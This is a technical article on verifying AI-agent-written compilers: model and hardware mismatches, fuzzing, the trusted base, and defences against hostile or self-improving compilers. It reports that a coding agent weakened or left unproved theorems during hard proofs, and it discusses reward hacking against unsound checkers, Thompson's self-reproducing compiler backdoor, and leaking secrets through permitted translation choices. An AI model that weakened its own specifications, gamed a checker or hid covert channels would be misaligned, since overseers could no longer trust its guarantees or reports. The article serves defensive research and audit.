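| Compare floating-point numbers | The model had the wrong order, and the printer used the wrong conditions for NaN | Possibly a wrong branch when a value is NaN |

The compiler probably always kept its conditions in `w0`, because otherwise many of the Livermore benchmarks, which ran correctly before the campaign, should have failed. In that case, the defect would have caused trouble only once someone changed the code generator to use another register, and every proof would still have passed.

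Compiled programs probably also compared ordinary negative numbers correctly, because they used the processor's own comparison instruction, which was right. The errors were in the model and in an axiom that linked it to the source language. Listing Axon's axioms would not have revealed this, because the axiom was meant to be there, so an auditor has to test whether such axioms are true.

A mismatch that Rinard already knew about does affect compiled programs. One of Axon's optimisations fuses a multiplication and an addition into a single instruction. The language and the model both define this instruction as rounding twice, once after each operation, but the processor rounds only at the end. If a = 1 + 2⁻³⁰, b = 1 − 2⁻³⁰ and c = −1, the exact value of a · b is 1 − 2⁻⁶⁰. This rounds to 1, so a · b + c is 0 with two roundings, but the fused instruction gives −2⁻⁶⁰. A program that tests whether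 the result is negative can therefore behave differently after optimisation, although the theorem rules this out.

None of ACDC's five repairs concerns this mismatch. Random testing may have missed it because the operands usually differed too much in size for the extra rounding to matter. Passing random tests is good evidence about common cases, but someone who knows the hardware should also choose test values by hand.

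### A register that the operating system can change

Comparing single instructions with the processor would probably not have caught Axon's use of `x18`, the register that macOS reserves. macOS may change the value in `x18` even when every instruction does what the model describes, but this will seldom happen during a test sequence of 32 instructions because the sequence finishes so quickly.

Rinard found the bug because a complete test program gave a different result from a reference version. The agent then added an explicit check that keeps the compiler from using `x16` and `x17`, which the linker needs, or `x18`. Audits should therefore run long-running programs on every operating system the compiler supports and compare its register use with the system's published rules.

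### Fuzzing the runtime and the unproved code

lean-zip, a Lean version of zlib written by Claude, has proofs for compression and decompression but not for all the surrounding code. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), a post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes an attempt in April to break it. The blogger removed all theorems and documentation so that signs of verification would not lead the attacking agent, also Claude, to give up. The agent's 16 fuzzers ran the library 105,823,818 times on generated inputs over about 19 hours.

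Testing revealed no memory error in the verified code, but it did reveal a heap overflow (a write past the end of a block of memory) in Lean's own runtime. To create an array of n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps round to 23, so the runtime reserves only 23 bytes and then reads up to n bytes of input into them. A 156-byte ZIP file was enough to trigger the overflow, and the flaw was in every version of Lean released until then.

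The fuzzers also crashed lean-zip's archive parser, which has no theorems proved about it, using a file that falsely declared several exabytes of data. The parser tried to reserve that much memory without checking the declared size.

The verified code has no memory errors more because it is written in Lean than because of the theorem. The theorem covers data that the library itself has compressed, whereas attackers send malformed files. Lean's rules for array access also protect the program against malformed files, but only if the runtime enforces them correctly.

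A verified compiler can also contain unproved code, such as its parser. ACDC tested Axon's parser by printing random programs as source text and parsing them again. All of the first 13,770,000 programs failed at their first line, because the printer declared each variable separately and the parser expected a single declaration. After four small repairs, 18,075,000 programs came back unchanged. But this test can't detect a mistake that the parser and printer share. If both treated a − b − c as a − (b − c), programs would still come back unchanged, but anyone who typed that expression would get the wrong answer. Compiling the same programs with another compiler and comparing their output would expose the mistake.

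Bugs in the checked part of Axon did much less damage. When the register allocator put two variables in the same register while the program still needed one of them, the certificate checker rejected the result.

### What remains outside the proof

Even an older, carefully studied compiler has a long list of trusted parts. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, examine where errors could still make CompCert generate wrong code. Monniaux and Six (2021), in *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination*, give an itemised list. It includes the software that turns the verified definitions into a running program, and a late step that expands some instructions, such as memory copies, without a proof. For a typical verified compiler, the following assumptions remain:

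| Component | What the guarantee assumes |
|---|---|
| Proof kernel | It accepts only valid proofs |
| Tools and runtime that execute the compiler | They run it as its definition in the proof assistant describes |
| Parser and assembly printer | They represent the program correctly |
| Assembler and linker | The machine code matches the assembly text, and libraries follow the same calling rules |
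| Operating system | It loads the code unchanged and preserves the program's memory and registers |
| Processor | It executes each instruction as the model describes |

One response is to avoid the unproved features. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes a nuclear plant control system whose developers compile the code with CompCert and avoid every extension that CompCert's proof does not cover, though they still use ordinary linkers.

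AI agents have also made it less work to extend the proofs to lower layers of the system. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports a proof about xv6, a small operating system for RISC-V processors. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, and the proof has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, which Claude Code helped write. The proof removes much of the operating system from the trusted base. The guarantee still depends on Rocq and on a model of the processor, its shared memory and its devices.

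In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) directed a small group of agents that in five weeks produced an application, a verified compiler and a RISC-V processor design, which he sent off for manufacture. Proofs and automatic equivalence checks cover the links in this chain one by one, and nobody reviewed the proofs by hand. The proofs and checks can establish that the design is right, but only testing an individual chip can reveal a manufacturing fault in it.

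## Guarding against a compiler that is hostile or rebuilds itself

An ordinary compiler bug does harm by accident, and most programs never trigger it. An AI model could do more harm. If developers reward it for whatever a checker accepts, it may find gaps in the checker that an accidental bug would rarely hit. A model that works against its users can also hide a fault where tests are unlikely to find it, such as behind a 64-bit password. A million random guesses would have about a 1 in 18 trillion chance of finding the password.

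### Retrying until the checker accepts

Suppose that 5% of a model's attempts at a translation are safe and pass the checker, 0.1% are unsafe and pass, and the checker rejects the rest. The compiler retries until something passes. If the attempts are independent, the share of unsafe programs among the accepted ones is

0.1 / (5 + 0.1) ≈ 2%

Allowing more retries raises the chance that the compiler returns an answer, from 41% within 10 attempts to 99.5% within 100, but does not change this share. Someone who compiles 1,000 functions this way should expect about 20 unsafe ones, even though only one attempt in 1,000 is both unsafe and accepted.

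A sound checker reduces the 0.1% to zero, and the share of unsafe programs becomes zero too, however bad the model is.

With an unsound checker, a better search can make things worse. Training on the checker's verdicts rewards safe and unsafe programs equally, as long as they pass. If training raises the rate of unsafe accepted attempts from 0.1% to 5%, and the safe rate stays the same, half of the accepted programs are unsafe. Selecting for speed has a similar effect. Suppose the compiler collects 100 accepted programs and keeps the fastest, and the unsafe ones are always faster because they skip bounds tests. It then keeps an unsafe program whenever there is at least one among the 100, which has a probability of

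1 − (50/51)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

The model and the checker are the same as before, and only the selection has changed. An error rate measured in ordinary use is therefore a poor guide to how often a compiler that searches extensively will make errors.

### What agents do when a proof is hard

Even if the checker is sound, an agent can cheat by changing what it has to prove, as agents did in several of the projects above. Rinard reports that essentially all the Axon agent's attempts to weaken a theorem or leave part of it unproved came during difficult proofs. His later projects went more smoothly when he and the agent first agreed on a clear goal and a written plan.

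This looks more like cutting corners than hostility, since the agent openly explained why it thought an incomplete proof was acceptable. Either way, the guarantee is just as weak, and comparing the theorem with a protected copy, as in the audit checklist, catches the change.

An agent can also game tests. A set of 24 benchmark programs drove Axon's development, so the agent could have written a compiler that worked on little else. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* looks for this with random programs that the agent had not seen. At first many of them led the certificate checker to reject an optimisation, for 21 different combinations of optimisation and failed condition. But the causes soon ran out:

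| Source of the random programs | Programs | Repairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| A generator similar to Csmith | 4,800 | 13 |
| The same kind of programs with their variables shuffled | 5,398 | 1 |
| The same kind of programs with code added or removed that does not affect the result | 3,758 | 0 |

A compiler fitted to its benchmarks would probably have kept failing in new ways. Rinard also examined each repair's code. He concluded that Axon had isolated defects but no systematic gaming, and that the repairs had not gamed their tests either.

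In two of the repairs, the agent stopped the rejections by not applying the optimisation in cases that were hard to certify. Rinard regards this as a reasonable engineering decision, and the checker was already discarding those optimisations. A less generous reading is that the agent, whose task was to eliminate rejections, chose the easiest way to do so.

Testing with random programs can expose a compiler that fails to generalise, but it would almost certainly miss one that misbehaves only on a single program its author chose.

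### A backdoor with no trace in the source

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described such a compiler in his Turing Award lecture. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, first gives a harmless example of how a compiler can contain information that its source code lacks. The C compiler was itself written in C, and Thompson wanted it to recognise `\v` as the vertical tab, which is character number 11. The first version of the new line had to give the number, but later versions did not:

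```c
if (c == 'v') return 11;      /* first version */
if (c == 'v') return '\v';    /* later versions */
```

Compiling the first version with the old compiler produced a new compiler that could translate `\v`, and so could compile the second version. The number 11 no longer appeared in the source, but each compiler binary inserted it into the next.

A backdoor can survive in the same way. Thompson altered a compiler in two ways. It added a second password that he knew when it compiled the Unix login program, and it put both alterations back in when it compiled its own source code. He could then delete the alterations from the source, and anyone who used the altered compiler to rebuild it from the clean source would still get the backdoor. He concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people who use untrusted code, and that an assembler, a loader or a processor's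 microcode could be altered to do the same thing.

According to *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Thompson actually tried his self-copying compiler on colleagues. A bug made the compiler one byte longer each time they rebuilt it. They noticed and experimented until they broke the self-copying part, perhaps without ever realising what it was. In 2015 a simpler attack reached the public when developers used a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's programming tool. According to one estimate, it added malicious code to more than 4,000 apps.

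An AI agent that writes a compiler and also builds the executable could carry out Thompson's attack. Even if users read every line of the compiler's source code, the executable they run might not match it.

### Compiling the compiler twice

Wheeler's reply, which builds on a short suggestion by Henry Spencer, is the subject of his doctoral dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010). Suppose A is a suspect compiler executable, K is supposed to be its source code, and A is supposed to be the result of compiling K with itself. The test requires a second, independent compiler T:

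1. Compile K with T. Call the result X.
2. Compile K with X. Call the result Y.
3. Compare Y with A, bit by bit.

X and A will normally contain different instructions, because different compilers produced them. But if both are correct translations of K, they behave the same way, so they must produce the same output when they compile K. If A contains a backdoor that reinserts itself during compilation and T does not, Y will lack the backdoor and the comparison will fail. Recompiling K with A would not reveal the backdoor, because A would reproduce it.

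If an older version of the compiler produced A, the first step uses the source of that older version instead. Wheeler gives a formal proof that equality means A corresponds exactly to K, under these assumptions:

- T, the machine that runs the test and the program that compares the files contain nothing malicious that affects the result.
- T gives every construct in the source it compiles the meaning that this source relies on.
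- The compiler that the source describes is deterministic, so that the same input always leads to the same output.

Wheeler also proves that the files are equal under normal conditions. A mismatch therefore means that some assumption is false, though the cause may be harmless, such as a timestamp. He demonstrated the method on four compilers, including GCC and a small Lisp compiler with a deliberate backdoor.

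The defender has an advantage because they can choose or write T after the attacker has acted. T can be slow and produce inefficient code, since it only has to compile one program. A small verified compiler would be ideal.

Developers of GNU Mes, a small C compiler for building a whole system from source, obtained identical files on three Linux distributions with three major versions of GCC. Wheeler welcomes this but considers the added confidence limited, because the systems share many components. The same concern applies to AI-written compilers, because if one model wrote both A and T, it could have put the same backdoor in both.

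Passing the test shows only that the source matches the executable, so someone still has to review the source for malicious code. Reviewers can do this for ordinary code, but if the compiler contains a language model, they cannot read its billions of numerical weights the way they read source code. The test is therefore most useful for the checker and the other conventional parts of an AI-driven compiler.

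### What a proof about the binary adds

Thompson's warning is about checking source code, but a proof can cover the machine code that runs. In his example, the compiled login program accepts a password that its source rejects, so no sound checker can accept a proof that the compiled program refines its source.

The choice of theorem is important here. A proof of memory safety would not catch the backdoor, because accepting an extra password need not involve any forbidden memory access. The available checks compare as follows:

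| Check | Backdoor only in the compiler's executable | Backdoor visible in the compiler's source |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the compiler's source | Misses it | Finds it if the reader notices |
| Rebuilding the compiler with itself | Misses it | Misses it |
| Diverse double-compiling | Finds it | Misses it |
| Memory-safety proof for the compiled login program | Misses it | Misses it |
| Refinement proof for the compiled login program | Finds it | Finds it |

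None of these checks finds a backdoor in the source code of the login program. Finding one requires either a specification of who may log in or someone to read the source carefully.

A compiler also translates the checker, and a hostile one could recognise the checker's source and weaken the resulting executable. Diverse double-compiling can rule this out for a checker's executable. Another solution is to run the compiler on its own source inside a proof assistant, as CakeML's developers did, so that the correctness theorem covers the resulting machine code. This still requires trusting the proof assistant's executable and the processor. Chips are much harder to compare than files, and Wheeler cites a 2016 demonstration of processor sabotage that a single employee at a chip factory could carry out.

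### A compiler that improves itself

In *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers* (2026), Adam Chlipala proposed the research challenge of building a compiler that can compile itself, uses large-scale parallel computing to search for better code, and has a formal proof of every requirement that turns out to matter. People worry that AI systems that design their own successors could amplify a small flaw with each generation. Compilers are a good place to study this risk because they have compiled themselves for decades and have a clear definition of correctness.

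CompCert can't compile itself, because it compiles C but is mostly written in Rocq's language. CakeML can compile itself, but Chlipala argues that existing verified compilers do only modest search and make little use of parallelism.

Correctness carries over from each compiler version to the next by induction. Let T now be the property that whenever a compiler translates a source program S into C, C refines S. Let B₀ be the first executable compiler. For each later version, somebody writes source code Kₙ₊₁ and proves that it satisfies T, and the current compiler Bₙ translates Kₙ₊₁ into Bₙ₊₁.

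1. Start: B₀ satisfies T.
2. Step: if Bₙ satisfies T, then Bₙ₊₁ refines Kₙ₊₁. Every output of Bₙ₊₁ is therefore one that Kₙ₊₁ allows, and all of those are correct. So Bₙ₊₁ satisfies T.

If the source stays the same and the compiler only finds faster machine code for it, a single proof covers every version, so errors do not accumulate. If each new version were instead checked only by tests and had a 99.9% chance of being correct, the chance that 1,000 versions in a row were correct would be only 37%.

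The argument requires T to stay fixed. T includes the definitions of both languages, the definition of refinement and the rules of proof. If each version could edit T, one might exclude programs with floating-point numbers and the next might exclude loops. Every proof would be valid, but the last theorem would guarantee very little. Agents already make such changes when proofs get hard, so a self-improving compiler should have no write access to T. People will sometimes have to change T, for example to support a new processor, and each change needs the same scrutiny as the original T.

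One reader raised the Löbian obstacle, a problem from mathematical logic. A consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove, in general, that whatever it proves is true. An AI that reasons within such a system therefore can't fully justify trusting a successor that acts on its own proofs in the same system. Chlipala replied that one can settle on a single proof system at the start and require every later version to come with a proof in that system. No version then has to prove that the system is consistent.

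This answer works for compilers because people outside the compiler choose to trust the proof system. A new version can even replace the proof checker with a faster one, if there is a proof that the new checker accepts only proofs that the old one accepts. Keel's developers proved a similar statement about their C checker. But a new version needs people's permission to adopt a stronger logic.

Another reader said that even a smaller part of the challenge, Basis's unfinished JavaScript compiler, already seemed too hard for current models. Axon and the Solidus back end show that agents can complete verified compilers for simpler languages, but neither compiles itself. Chlipala expects today's machine learning to play only a supporting role in his own solution.

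### How permitted choices can leak secrets

Chlipala warns that a correct compiler can still leak information through the choices its specification leaves open. His example is an email server that is allowed to list an employee's messages in any order. A malicious server could choose the order based on what is in the boss's inbox. Every list would meet the specification, but the employee could learn something about the boss's messages.

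A compiler has many more such choices. Suppose it may translate a doubling as either x + x or 2 · x. It could then hide a 256-bit secret key in a program with 256 doublings, one bit per choice. If the compiler is a service with many customers, it could hide one customer's confidential code in another customer's program. The resulting program would still satisfy refinement. Banning all choice would also ban the search for better translations.

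He also warns about timing. Even if the email server always gives the same answer, it might take longer when the boss has more mail. Making the total time constant isn't enough, because another program on the same cloud machine might observe when the server writes to memory, and the pattern of writes could depend on the secret.

### Choosing once from a menu

As a remedy, Chlipala proposes that people define a menu of acceptable deterministic behaviours and let the system choose one. The system then "gets to surprise us exactly once". In symbols, the system picks a function f from the menu M, after which

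behaviour(p, s) = f(p) for all public inputs p and all secrets s

where the behaviour includes anything an attacker can observe, such as timing. This is the form that Conoly and colleagues use to define constant time.

For the compiler service, f would turn a customer's source code and the public settings into one particular target program. Other customers' code is not an input to f, so it can't affect the result. The compiler can still search among millions of translations, as long as the same input always leads to the same choice. The search can't stop after a fixed time, such as 60 seconds, because a busy machine would get through fewer candidates. It can stop after a million candidates if it settles ties by a fixed rule, even if many processors share the work. Diverse double-compiling needs the same kind of determinism.

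The remedy is sound for compilers only if the system chooses before it has access to any secrets. A choice among N functions can carry up to log₂ N bits, so one choice from 2²⁵⁶ functions could reveal an entire 256-bit key. A self-improving compiler chooses again with every new version. If it learns from customers' code between versions, each new version could leak that code, so the process that selects new versions should never see confidential programs.

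Determinism alone would not stop Thompson's backdoor, since a function can deterministically sabotage one program, so every function on the menu must also satisfy T. Timing is harder to control because longer programs normally take longer to compile. The service would have to treat the length of a customer's code as public, or compile each customer's code on a separate machine.

Chlipala hopes the same idea can help with AI alignment more broadly, and imagines a menu of different factory designs that all respect human rights. People can state precisely what belongs on the menu for compilers, but nobody has a comparable definition for human rights, and the remedy does not supply one.

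His follow-up, *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, considers AI agents that keep their skills in separate code modules and constantly replace them. Separate modules are easier to inspect, but he notes that a clean design is of little use if the modules are malicious. A proof for each module would help, but some policies concern the whole system. If one module may read a secret and another may use the network, each can satisfy its own policy while together they send the secret out. The proof therefore has to cover the combination, and a replacement must preserve whatever that proof assumes about the old module.
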